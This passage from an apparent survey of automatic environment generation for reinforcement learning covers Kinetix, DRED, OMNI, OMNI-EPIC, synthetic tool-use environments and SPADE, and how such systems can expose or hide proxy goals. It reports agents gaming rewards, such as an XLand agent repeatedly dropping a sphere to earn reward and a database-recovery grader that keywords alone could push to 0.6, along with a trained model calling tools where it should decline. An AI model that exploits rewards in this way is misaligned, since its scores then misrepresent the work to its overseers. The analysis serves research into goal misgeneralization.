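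Recent work in Craftax has looked for other ways to choose training tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* applies learnability to levels written by a language model. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model can improve a curriculum over 256 goals by judging which are feasible and which would help with later ones. Each goal has a text description and gives a reward of 1 when the agent achieves it.

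### Why useful levels may become rarer

The poor results on Large levels are consistent with a general concern about rich environments, which the blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* calls the curse of dimensionality. As a generator gains parameters, the number of possible levels grows rapidly, but the levels of interest make up only a small, highly structured subset. The post's extreme example is a robot simulator that accepts any configuration file as a level, where a search with no prior knowledge would never make progress.

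A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose each part in a random Kinetix level has an independent 80% chance of leaving the level usable. Not counting the surrounding box, a Small level has 5 parts, a Medium level 9 and a Large level 20. About 33% of Small levels, 13% of Medium levels and 1% of Large levels would then be usable. Out of 12,288 random levels of each size, that is about 4,000 Small levels but only about 140 Large ones. Trying ten times as many levels would compensate for about ten extra parts, so faster simulation can offset only a modest increase in level size.

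Real levels don't follow this model exactly. An extra motor can make an impossible level solvable, and many extra shapes make no difference. In Kinetix, random levels did have low learnability, but the 1,024 that SFL selected had high learnability throughout training at all three sizes, so learnable levels were common enough to find. A proxy search needs levels that are playable and also separate the proxy from the intended goal, so fewer levels will qualify.

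Even a space with only a few parameters can be difficult to train in if most of their range is too hard. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, eight numbers describe the terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. For three of the robots, none of the 14 training methods produced an agent that solved more than 5% of random terrains at full difficulty. For the Go1 robot, moving each training terrain nine-tenths of the way towards flat ground raised domain randomization's success from 35% to 62% on fairly gentle random terrain, and from 30% to 39% on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on. A curriculum that made the terrain harder as the robot succeeded reached 62% and 46% on the same two kinds of terrain.

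These remedies work because the experimenters knew where the easy levels were. In most level spaces, nothing corresponds so neatly to flat ground.

### Keeping generated levels close to examples

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, propose starting from a set of example levels instead. Their method, data-regularised environment design, generates new levels that resemble the examples:

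1. A neural network learns to compress each example level into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the level from that list.
2. The method takes two examples, blends their lists and rebuilds a new level from the result.
3. The agent tries the new level without learning from it. The method discards the level if the agent never succeeds, and otherwise stores it if its score is high enough.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of examples and generated levels, with the generated ones phased in gradually.

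Garcin and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent sees only the squares next to it. In all 512 example levels, moss tends to grow near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Random generation and ACCEL's edits do not preserve this pattern. Agents trained on levels from either method did poorly on both the examples and new levels of the same kind. Starting ACCEL from the 512 examples did not help, because its edits soon made the levels unlike the examples.

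Agents trained with DRED earned about 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels of the same kind. They also solved about three times as many levels when the levels were nine times larger than those in training. Garcin and colleagues expect drift to get worse in spaces with more parameters, but they had not tested DRED outside gridworlds.

A proxy search could fail if it stays close to the examples. Suppose the 512 examples were cheese mazes with the cheese always in the corner. A network trained on them would learn to put the cheese there, and every blend of two examples would very likely have it there too. The method would preserve the regularity that lets the mouse learn the wrong goal. Step 3 would also discard any rare maze with the cheese elsewhere if the mouse never reached it.

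The method cannot distinguish a useful clue, like the moss, from an accident of the data, like the corner, because the difference depends on whether the pattern will hold in deployment. A designer could keep most features close to the examples and let a few vary freely, but choosing those few is close to guessing the proxy in advance.

### What a fixed reward rule makes easier

The theoretical guarantee against proxy goals assumes that the reward is correct on unusual levels. Kinetix meets this assumption for its own rule, because the engine can detect whether the green shape has touched the blue one on any level, and the reward doesn't have to be rewritten when the blue shape moves. Jax2D is also deterministic, so one successful attempt proves that a level is solvable, although repeated failures don't prove that it is impossible.

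A rule that a program can check may still fail to capture what its author wanted. One handmade XLand task rewards the agent while a sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's grip. An earlier version of the agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, collecting reward while it fell. A later version threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it from rolling back. Both behaviours satisfy the rule, but only the second does what the task's name, Stop Rolling, suggests. In a regret-based search, dropping the sphere would count as a mistake only because it earns less reward.

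The distance bonus in Kinetix could also teach an agent a proxy goal, "get closer to blue". In a handmade level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from blue to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on that level, with the bonus, never reached blue in 1 billion steps. The agent trained on random levels had never seen Car-Ramp but solved it in about 5% of attempts, and reliably after a little further training. Practice on varied levels had apparently taught it to do more than move straight towards the target. Matthews and colleagues caution that they saw this in only 2 of the 74 handmade levels.

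### A planted proxy: green always starts to the left of blue

Nobody appears to have tested for goal misgeneralization in Kinetix, but a test could work as follows. The intended goal is to make green touch blue, and the proxy goal is to move green to the right. Green starts to the left of blue in ordinary training levels and to the right of it in distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of random levels. To make the proxy work well on ordinary levels, the experimenter could make blue a tall block against the right-hand wall, since green might otherwise pass underneath it.

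An easy way to make a distinguishing level is to reflect an ordinary level from left to right, including its motors, thrusters and joint limits. Gravity points straight down, so the physics stays the same apart from small numerical differences. Any solution to the original also solves the reflection once the agent's controls are reversed to match. The two levels therefore have the same best achievable return, even if that return is unknown.

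This provides something that the usual scores lack. The agent's average return on the original is a lower bound on the best return in the reflection, so

regret(reflection) ≥ return(original) − return(reflection).

The table gives made-up success rates for three cases. It leaves out the distance bonus and the small effect of delay, so the success rate equals the return.

| Case | Original | Reflection | Learnability of reflection | Lower bound on regret |
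|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always moves right | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agent goes to blue | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Level is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the cheese mazes, learnability is zero both for the level where the agent follows its proxy and for the impossible one, but comparing them with the original is enough to distinguish the two, without a planner or a second agent. This comparison misses levels that the agent cannot solve in either direction, and someone has to think of reflection. In Kinetix, reflection is a natural change to try even without suspecting a particular proxy. Swapping green and blue would be another natural change in a level with no red shapes, because the rule treats the two colours alike.

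As with POET, a low score alone would not show that the agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that has only needed to go right may not know how to drive a car or a walking robot to the left. Ordinary levels like Car-Ramp, which require a run-up, would give it some practice at this.

Matthews and colleagues also used a test that could help distinguish the two explanations. They put blue out of reach at the top of the level, at different horizontal positions, and measured whether the agent moved underneath it. Their general agent followed blue closely when it controlled a car or a thruster-driven body, and less closely when it controlled a snake or random bodies. An agent with the planted proxy would go to the right-hand wall wherever blue was, while one that only lacked skill might follow blue on the right and struggle on the left.

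The distance bonus would also affect the result. In a reflected level, every move to the right takes green farther from blue and slightly reduces the reward, so the agent could unlearn the proxy without ever touching blue. Without the bonus, an agent that always moves right would get no signal from reflected levels, as in the hardest cases of the cheese maze. An experimenter should therefore run the test with and without the bonus.

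Such an experiment could search about as widely as the maze experiment. With the settings Matthews and colleagues used, SFL would draw a new batch of 12,288 levels about 75 times during 5 billion steps, or roughly 900,000 levels in all. If one level in 100,000 were distinguishing, that total would include about nine such levels, compared with about 16 in a cheese maze run.

The runs would take more computing time than in the maze, but a manageable amount. On one graphics processor, 5 billion steps take about 35 hours with Small levels and 70 with Large ones. Testing four training methods at five values of α, with three runs of each combination, would take 60 runs, or about 2,100 hours for Small levels. Four processors could finish that in just over three weeks.

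## OMNI-EPIC and other systems in which language models write the environments

Every generator described so far builds environments from a fixed set of elements. A Kinetix level can combine these in many ways, but it can't contain a locked door or a deadline because nobody programmed those into the generator. Some researchers have tried to remove this limit by having a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, write each environment as a program.

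### From parameters to programs

When each level is a program, levels can differ in their objects, rules of movement, rewards and conditions for ending an episode. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) point out in *OMNI-EPIC* that Python can express any computation, so a system that writes Python could in principle create any computable environment. Their system is narrower because it writes code for only one physics simulator, PyBullet.

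A search may not find every environment that code can express. Random edits work less well on programs than on mazes, because changing a single character often stops a program from running. A language model makes the search practical because most of what it writes resembles programs that people write. For the same reason, it may seldom write environments unlike anything in its training data. Faldor and colleagues found no copies of their environments online, but they cannot rule out that the environments resemble existing ones.

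### OMNI: a language model judges which tasks are worth learning

A very large space of levels contains endless trivial variations, many of which an agent can learn. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to filter out these variations.

OMNI first measures learning progress, roughly how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the success rate and favours tasks where the two differ most. A task the agent always passes or always fails has no learning progress. OMNI then prompts a language model to pick the tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the sampling weight of the rest by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues chose a language model for this because agents tend to exploit simple formulas for novelty, for example by producing many results that differ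 only superficially.

The OMNI paper tested its method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The task list contained 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones (such as collecting more of the same item), and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The paper also used BabyAI, a gridworld with 1,364 kinds of instruction. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

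| How tasks were chosen | Crafter: tasks learned, of 105 possible | Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | BabyAI: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI did almost as well as a version with a perfect judge. But the experimenters had decided in advance which tasks were boring, so the results mainly show that a language model can recognise repetition.

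In a simulated kitchen, the language model GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote conditions that a program could check, such as whether a potato had been sliced. OMNI-EPIC extends this idea by having a language model write the whole environment.

### How OMNI-EPIC works

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each with a description, its code and a record of whether an agent learned it. The archive starts with three descriptions, and the system then repeats these steps:

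1. It picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including failures. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
2. A language model turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward, the end of the episode and a separate success check. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
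3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. The system discards the task if the model doesn't judge it interestingly new.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task.
5. The success check decides whether the agent has learned the task. If it hasn't, a language model revises the environment, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the agent tries again.
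6. The task goes into the archive as a success or, after a set number of attempts, as a failure.

For the task "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and regular leg movements, while the success check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. The agent never trains on the check, so Faldor and colleagues consider it less open to exploitation than the reward.

### What OMNI-EPIC produced

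To see what tasks OMNI-EPIC would generate, Faldor and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds without training agents, treating every task as learned. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the system wrote later tasks with moving platforms, levers, and balls to kick at moving targets.

OMNI-EPIC also reports five shorter runs that included training, using a simulated wheeled robot with six possible actions. In the run described in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one more as uninteresting. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two into one task, which an agent also learned. When an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

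Two ablations measured the effect of removing either the archive or the judgements of interestingness. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks than either reduced version, measured by how much of a map of task descriptions and code the tasks covered. It also did better on a version of ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new environments created and solved. However, this version counts a task only if a language model rates it as interesting, which favours a system that uses a language model to select interesting tasks.

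The success check was less reliable, matching people's judgements only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and did not test whether skills carried over to other tasks.

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such skills carry over to a physical robot. A language model wrote programs that generate obstacle courses for a simulated four-legged robot, and made the courses harder as the robot improved. The resulting skills transferred to a real robot, which did better than robots trained on courses designed by people. As in POET, the robot had the same goal on every terrain.

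### Simulated services for language-model agents

By 2026, much of this work had moved to environments in which the agent is itself a language model. These environments imitate services such as online shops or email accounts. Each has a database and a set of tools, which are functions the agent can call, for example to cancel an order. A level here is one task and the database's starting contents.

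*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, which starts from the names of 100 popular websites. A language model invents services and ten tasks for each, then writes the database, the tools and the code that checks the result. Each environment costs about 57 cents. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead infers services from existing collections of tasks, at about $1 per environment and 6 cents per task scenario.

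*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent collect real data from the web to make its environments more realistic. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a request in plain English into tasks for personal assistants that use email, calendars and files. Generating 1,040 environments with it cost $80, or about 8 cents each.

| System | Scale | Main checks on the environments and tasks |
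|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | The code must run |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments, about 7,000 scenarios | At least 85% of test calls must behave as expected |
| Agent-World | 1,978 environments | Each tool must pass over half its tests; a test agent must solve each task in at least 2 of 5 attempts |
| ClawEnvKit | 1,040 environments | The task must be well formed, cover the request and look solvable to a language model |

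### Checking that the task can be done

Running the code catches the simplest errors. In Agent World Model, 87–88% of first attempts ran at each of three stages: the database, its sample data and the environment's code. If the failures were independent, about a third of environments would have needed at least one repair. The pipeline accepted an error rate of up to 10% at each stage to save money.

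Because code can run and still do the wrong thing, EnvScaler has one language model make 100 test calls to the tools, some deliberately invalid, while another reads the code and judges each result. The 85% threshold can still leave long tasks unreliable. If each call worked 85% of the time, independently of the others, a task that needed 15 calls would run without a fault only about 9% of the time. Real faults tend to cluster in particular tools and unusual inputs, so most tasks should run without a fault more often than that.

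Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from Agent World Model and 100 from EnvScaler. The models found bugs in 74–88% of the environments, depending on the system and the model. They classified 12–14% of Agent World Model's tasks and 47–57% of EnvScaler's as blocked by bugs. These figures come from a competing team, but EnvScaler's higher rate is consistent with its testing of individual tools rather than whole tasks.

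Agent-World tests whole tasks by having an agent attempt each one five times. ClawEnvKit has a language model judge whether a task is solvable, and discards the task if three retries fail to produce a valid version. Agent World Model has no such test, and the three agents trained on it never solved 24–28% of their tasks. Some of these were probably impossible because of bugs and others just too hard, the same ambiguity that designers faced in the mazes.

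### Checking that the score measures the task

In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider methods for checking correctness well established, and say that diversity, complexity and realism need more research. But even correctness is hard to check when a score has to reflect the task's purpose.

EnvScaler divides each task into conditions, such as "the order is cancelled", and rewards the agent for the share that are true in the final database. Agent World Model uses code to compare the database before and after the attempt, then gives the result and a record of the agent's actions to a language model, which judges the attempt. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 65.9 after training with both the code and the language model's verdicts, compared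 with 60.0 with code alone and 55.5 with the verdicts alone. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts five times each, its verdicts were inconsistent about 9% of the time. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

ClawEnvKit rates its tasks for coherence, which includes whether the scoring captures the intent of the task or only a proxy for it. Its tasks averaged 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for human-written tasks. Li and colleagues say the difference arose because the language model doing the rating could not inspect the grading code of the human-written tasks.

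They also examined 52 attempts that had many tool calls but low scores, and found no correct solution that had been marked down. In a search for proxies, incorrect solutions that score well matter more. In one of their example tasks, the agent has to recover a damaged database. It gets 45% of the completion score for mentioning the right technical words and another 5% for creating a file with the right name. Completion makes up 80% of the total. The other 20% is for recovering from simulated service errors, and the agent gets it automatically when there are none. An agent that used the right words and file name but recovered no data could therefore score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, even if the language-model judge gave it zero.

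### What training gained

ClawEnvKit is a benchmark, and its developers report no training results. The other three teams all trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model:

| Training environments | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | BFCL, version 3 | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| Agent World Model | MCP-Universe (real online services) | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| EnvScaler | BFCL, version 3, multi-turn part | 28.9 | 41.9 |
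| EnvScaler | Tau-Bench (customer service) | 38.2 | 44.8 |
| Agent-World | BFCL, version 4 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| Agent-World | MCP-Mark (real online services) | 2.4 | 8.9 |

The gains for EnvScaler and Agent-World include the effect of a first training stage in which the model imitated a stronger one. In EnvScaler, that stage accounted for about 8 of the 13 points gained on the BFCL test. Agent World Model used reinforcement learning alone.

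A smaller Qwen3 model trained on only 10 environments from Agent World Model became much worse on the benchmarks, probably because it overfit to those few environments. It did better when trained on 100 environments, and better still with 526.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers test a model. EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model scored 34 on one category of BFCL tests when Wang and colleagues ran them, and 89 when Dong and colleagues did. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues had also changed how models call the tools.

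Agent-World adds a loop that trains the agent on its weaknesses. It writes new tasks in a sample of environments and tests the agent on them. A diagnosis agent then studies the failures and writes instructions for tasks that target the weaknesses, and training continues on those tasks. After two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved from 52.4 to 55.8 on BFCL and from 29.5 to 38.1 on the database part of MCP-Mark. The baseline is the same model before these rounds, so some of the gain may come just from training longer.

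### A habit that solvable tasks cannot correct

The training results may include an example of a proxy. Agent World Model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall BFCL score but lowered its score on the hallucination tests from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is a reward for correctly formatted tool calls, which encouraged the agent to use tools and penalised it for declining to use them. The evidence is limited, because the scores of a smaller and a larger model hardly changed.

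In this pipeline, the goals "call a tool" and "do what the user needs" almost always require the same behaviour, because the language model designs the database and tools so that every task can be done. A level that distinguished the two goals would set a task that no available tool fits, and the agent should say so. A language model could easily write such a level, but the pipeline's instructions rule it out.

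EnvScaler has a similar gap, since its training data contains no tasks with missing tools. Imitation training raised its 8-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary multi-turn tests from 32.0 to 47.0, but the score on tests with a missing function went from 33.5 to 33.0. Removing unsolvable levels saved training time in the mazes, but some impossible requests are worth keeping when training an assistant, provided the reward counts a refusal as correct.

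### Asking for novelty can hide a proxy

A language model could put CoinRun's coin behind the starting point even if nobody had supplied a setting for the coin's position, whereas ACCEL could create its first distinguishing maze only because a person had allowed edits that move the cheese.

But OMNI-EPIC is meant to generate tasks that are interestingly new. Faldor and colleagues give kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions as an example of a learnable variation with little value. Moving a coin or a piece of cheese looks like the same kind of variation, yet it exposed the proxies in CoinRun and the maze. If such levels were judged boring, OMNI would give them a thousandth of their normal weight, and OMNI-EPIC would discard them before any agent had tried them.

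The way OMNI-EPIC handles failure could also let a proxy persist. Suppose a robot has learned to run to the far end of a bridge, and a new task requires it to stop at a flag halfway across. If it still runs past the flag after training, the language model has to revise the environment. An easy revision is to move the flag to the far end, where the robot will succeed without having learned anything about flags. If the robot keeps failing the task, later tasks may leave out flags, just as they left out pushing boxes. The archive would still record the failure, so a person could search it for tasks that seem easy but that agents could not learn.

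Agent-World's diagnosis loop is more promising because it looks for failures and writes more tasks like them. The diagnosis agent also reads a record of what the trained agent did, so it might notice when that agent competently did the wrong thing, although its current instructions are to look for missing capabilities.

### Reference solutions could make regret measurable

Some of Agent-World's tasks come with a known solution, which JaxNav and Kinetix levels lack. A language model writes a script that solves the task, and the pipeline runs it to obtain the correct answer. If the script is right, the best achievable reward is 1, so the agent's regret is 1 minus its success rate. A working solution would therefore distinguish a solvable task that the agent always fails from an impossible one, which learnability cannot do.

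Agent-World doesn't use its scripts in this way. It also discards any task its test agent solves in fewer than two of five attempts. A task the agent solves half the time has an 81% chance of passing this filter, but one it solves 10% of the time has an 8% chance. If the test agent shares the trained agent's proxy, the filter removes the tasks that would best expose that proxy. A search for proxies should keep every task whose script works, even if no agent has solved it.

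### When the same model writes the task and the reward

A reference solution or success check is useful only if it reflects what the task was meant to achieve. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model writes the success check along with the world and the reward, so one wrong assumption can affect all three. If that assumption were that coins always mark the end of a course, the check for "collect the coin" might test only whether the robot has passed a certain point. A regret-based search would then reinforce this proxy, as it would in a maze that rewarded reaching the corner.

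As a safeguard, a different language model could write a second check from the task description alone, and researchers could examine the levels where the two checks disagree. Agreement would be less informative than disagreement, because models trained on similar text may make the same assumptions.

Another difficulty is that when the reward changes from level to level, a single agent that cannot tell which task it faces has to guess, as in the T-mazes. For example, Faldor and colleagues describe two tasks in the same simulated world, one that rewards hitting a moving target with a ball and one that penalises touching it. OMNI-EPIC avoids a conflict by training a specialist for each task. Agents that read the task description also largely avoid this problem.

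### Aiming the search

These systems cannot search as widely as a maze generator. One training run in the cheese maze covered about 1.6 million mazes. At ClawEnvKit's price, generating that many environments would cost about $123,000, excluding the cost of running agents. A language model would therefore have to aim for distinguishing levels rather than rely on a wide search to find them.

A small experiment could measure how well a language model can write levels that distinguish pursuit of the intended goal from pursuit of a proxy. An experimenter would invent a small game in which the proxy coincides with the goal on ordinary levels, then give the model the game's code and some of those levels. The experimenter would ask for 100 interesting new levels, 100 difficult ones, and 100 on which an agent might turn out to have learned the wrong goal, then count the distinguishing levels in each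 set. This would not require training an agent. The game would have to be new, because a model trained on text about CoinRun might move the coin from memory.

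## SPADE: a language model trained to write environments at the edge of its own ability

*SPADE* (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments; Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) trains a single language model both to write Python environments and to solve them. In OMNI-EPIC and the pipelines for simulated services, the model that writes the environments never learns from how useful they are. In SPADE, the model's reward for writing depends partly on an estimate of regret.

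### One model in two roles

The model's instructions tell it whether to act as the designer or as the agent. In the main experiments the environments are text games, and each round has five steps:

1. The designer receives a skill to test, such as logical deduction, a document drawn from 15,000 mathematics and science texts, and some earlier high-regret games from a memory. It writes a new game that uses an idea from the document.
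2. A program checks that the code runs. If it doesn't, the designer tries again, up to five times.
3. The same model, in a separate call, reads the game's code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the key idea and the expected answer format, but it must not give the exact answer.
4. The agent, which never sees the code, plays each game 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it.
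5. The agent learns from its attempts without the hint. The designer learns from a reward that depends on both kinds of attempt. Both updates change the same weights.

A round covers 24 games and four training steps, and a full run has 400 steps. At each step, the agent attempts every game 16 times without the hint, and training favours the attempts that scored above the average for that game. If all 16 attempts get the same return, the agent learns nothing from them.

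### Regret from a hint

For an environment *e* with hint *h*, the estimate of regret is

regret(*e*) = *R*(*e* | *h*) − *R*(*e*),

where *R*(*e* | *h*) is the agent's average return over 16 attempts with the hint and *R*(*e*) is its average over 16 attempts without it. The hinted agent plays the part of the antagonist in PAIRED, so SPADE doesn't need to train a second agent. The estimate separates three cases:

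- **High regret:** the agent succeeds with the hint but not without it, so the environment is at the edge of its ability.
- **Low regret, high returns:** the agent succeeds either way and has mastered the environment.
- **Low regret, low returns:** the agent fails even with the hint, so the environment is probably too hard or impossible.

Suppose a designer wrote the cheese maze as a text game. When the cheese is away from the corner, the corner-running mouse gets a return of 0. A hint that the cheese can be anywhere on the map might raise that to 0.99, giving an estimated regret of 0.99. If walls seal off the cheese, the hint can't help and the estimated regret is 0. Learnability and the best-observed return are 0 for both mazes.

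A hint can also raise the return for less interesting reasons. Early in training, the agent often failed because it answered in the wrong format, and the hint includes the correct format. A hint can also nearly give away the solution. In a game about optical fibre, the hint gave the agent almost the whole pattern of measurements to make, and the average return rose from 0 to 1. In a game about audio settings, the hint only narrowed the range to search, and the return rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

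### An equilibrium without hints

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this game, the designer and the agent can settle only when the agent no longer needs hints anywhere. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The designer writes only valid environments, whose rewards a program can check.
- With the hint, any version of the agent gets the best return that training could produce without hints.
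- Some single policy can match the hinted returns in every environment without seeing a hint.

At an equilibrium, regret is zero on every environment the designer currently chooses, because if the hint raised the agent's return on any of them, the agent would gain by switching to the policy that matches hinted play. If regret were positive on some other environment, the designer would gain by choosing only that one. Regret is therefore zero everywhere, and by the second assumption the agent gets the best achievable return on every valid environment.

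Like Theorem 2 for the mazes, this result would rule out a harmful proxy goal if the rewards are correct and the designer can write distinguishing levels. But the second assumption is very demanding, because it requires even a mouse with the strongest tendency to run to the corner to go straight to the cheese once it has read the hint. In the experiments, hints sometimes lowered the agent's return.

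The third assumption fails when a hint contains something the agent cannot find out, such as the correct direction in one of Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes. The measured regret would then be high even though the agent made no mistake, and a designer could learn to exploit this. The rule against giving the exact answer helps only if the model writing the hint follows it.

### The reward that the designer actually received

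The proof uses regret alone as the designer's reward. In the experiments, regret had a weight of only 0.4, and the other 0.6 depended on how often the agent won:

reward = 0.4 · min(1, max(0, regret) / 0.15) + 0.6 · band(*w*).

Here *w* is the agent's win rate without the hint over all 64 attempts. The band term is 1 when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, falls linearly to 0 at 0.15 and 0.85, and is 0 beyond those points. Like learnability, it favours games that the agent wins about half the time.

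The table applies these settings to made-up games in which a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0.

| Game | Win rate without hint | Win rate with hint | Regret part | Band part | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-won, helpful hint | 50% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Won a quarter of the time, hint solves it | 25% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Half-won, useless hint | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
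| Always failed, hint solves it | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always failed, hint doesn't help | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always won | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the blended reward, a game that the agent always fails without a hint but would win with one scores lower than a game that it wins half the time with or without a hint. Regret alone would rank the first game above the second. For the two rewards to be equal, the agent would have to win the first game about 23% of the time without the hint. By the same formula, the fibre game would receive a reward of about 0.40 and the audio game 0.76, if their returns equal their win rates.

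The regret part also stops growing at 0.15, so the designer gains nothing by finding a game with a regret of 1 instead of 0.15. And 16 attempts are too few to measure such small differences. If the agent wins half the time with or without the hint, the hinted attempts will include at least three more wins than the unhinted ones about 19% of the time by chance, which is enough for the full regret reward. Because the formula turns negative estimates into zero, these errors don't cancel out, and they raise the average reward for such a game from 0.60 to about 0.73.

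The equilibrium result does not hold for this reward. Suppose the designer can choose between a fair coin-guessing game, where no hint helps, and a maze that the corner-running mouse always fails without a hint. The designer's reward is 0.60 for the coin game and 0.40 for the maze, so it keeps choosing the coin game. The agent already guesses as well as possible, so neither side can improve its own reward, even though the mouse still runs to the corner.

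Before each update, SPADE subtracts from each game's reward the average for that round's games on the same skill. A reward of 0.40 therefore discourages the designer if its other games earned more and encourages it if they earned less. At the start of the main run, only 16% of games had a win rate between 20% and 80%, so a game the agent always failed could have scored above average if it had a good hint. By the end, 31% of games were in that range, which makes such a result less likely.

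### Results on games and tool use

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 language models and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles. They compared SPADE with two other sources of training environments. One was a fixed set that the same Qwen3 model wrote in advance. The other was RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty.

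| Model size | Before training | Fixed set from the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the largest model's gain came from the four sets of logic and calculation puzzles, where its scores rose by 6 to 18 points. Its scores on two mathematics competitions rose by about 1 point each.

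In a second set of experiments, the designer wrote simulated services with tools, like those of Agent World Model and EnvScaler. The 30-billion-parameter model improved from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and from 62.0 to 75.9 on the agent tasks of ACEBench, another test of tool use. At 8 billion parameters, SPADE scored 41.8 on the BFCL test, while EnvScaler, Agent-World and Agent World Model reported 41.9, 44.5 and 45.0. The teams used different versions of the test and different training budgets, but these figures provide no evidence that a trained designer beats a fixed pipeline at that size.

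How long the gains last is less clear. In the paper, the best version of the 30-billion-parameter games model came at step 303, and its scores held up late in the run. According to spade-rl's *SPADE-Qwen3-30B-A3B-Games*, the project's page for the released model, scores peaked early and then declined, so the team released the version from iteration 79. The page and the paper may describe different runs.

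### What each part of SPADE contributes

The next table shows the results when Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system in the games experiments. Each score comes from the best version of the model in that run, chosen on the same eight benchmarks.

| 30-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different designer reward, without hints | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
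| No outside documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |

The alternative reward measured how much the agent's success on a game differed from its recent average for that skill. It can give a mastered game as high a score as a hopeless one, yet it achieved about 70% of SPADE's gain. Nobody tested the band term alone, so the value of the hints remains uncertain.

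Results from the smaller models raise further doubts about the hints. Measured regret stayed positive only for the largest model. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, it fell below zero for long stretches, meaning the agent did worse with the hint than without it. SPADE counts negative regret as zero, so for much of those runs the designer was probably learning mainly from the win rate. Both smaller models still improved by more than 5 points.

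Training on games from an untrained designer left the model almost 10 points worse than no training. Training on a fixed set of games that the same model had written in advance did not cause this drop. One possible reason is that the designer and the agent share weights, so training the agent also changed how the model wrote games, and nothing corrected that change.

The outside documents kept the games varied. Without them, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row between steps 290 and 312, changing little apart from the layout. With them, a single batch at step 296 covered probability, quantum measurement and radar, among other subjects. Liu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score,

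exp(−Σ λ_*i* · log λ_*i*),

where the λ_*i* are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how similar each pair of games is, scaled to add up to 1. The score is 1 for 24 identical games and would be 24 for 24 completely dissimilar ones. With documents, it stayed at about 21 throughout training. Without them, it rose from 1.6 to 5.2 by about step 100, then fell back to about 2. The benchmark scores in that run peaked at about the same time as the variety did.

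*SPICE*, an earlier self-play method that also draws on documents, rests on the same idea that a closed loop can only recombine what is already in the model. The GPT-5.5 set may have done worse because its games were too alike, not because they were fixed. Its Vendi score, a measure of variety, was 12 when scaled to 100 games, compared with 68 for SPADE.

The memory holds up to 200 earlier games and the regret for each. The designer uses high-regret games as starting points for new ones, much as ACCEL edits the levels in its buffer. Removing the memory left the games just as varied but lowered the benchmark average by 5 points.

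### Faults that the checks missed

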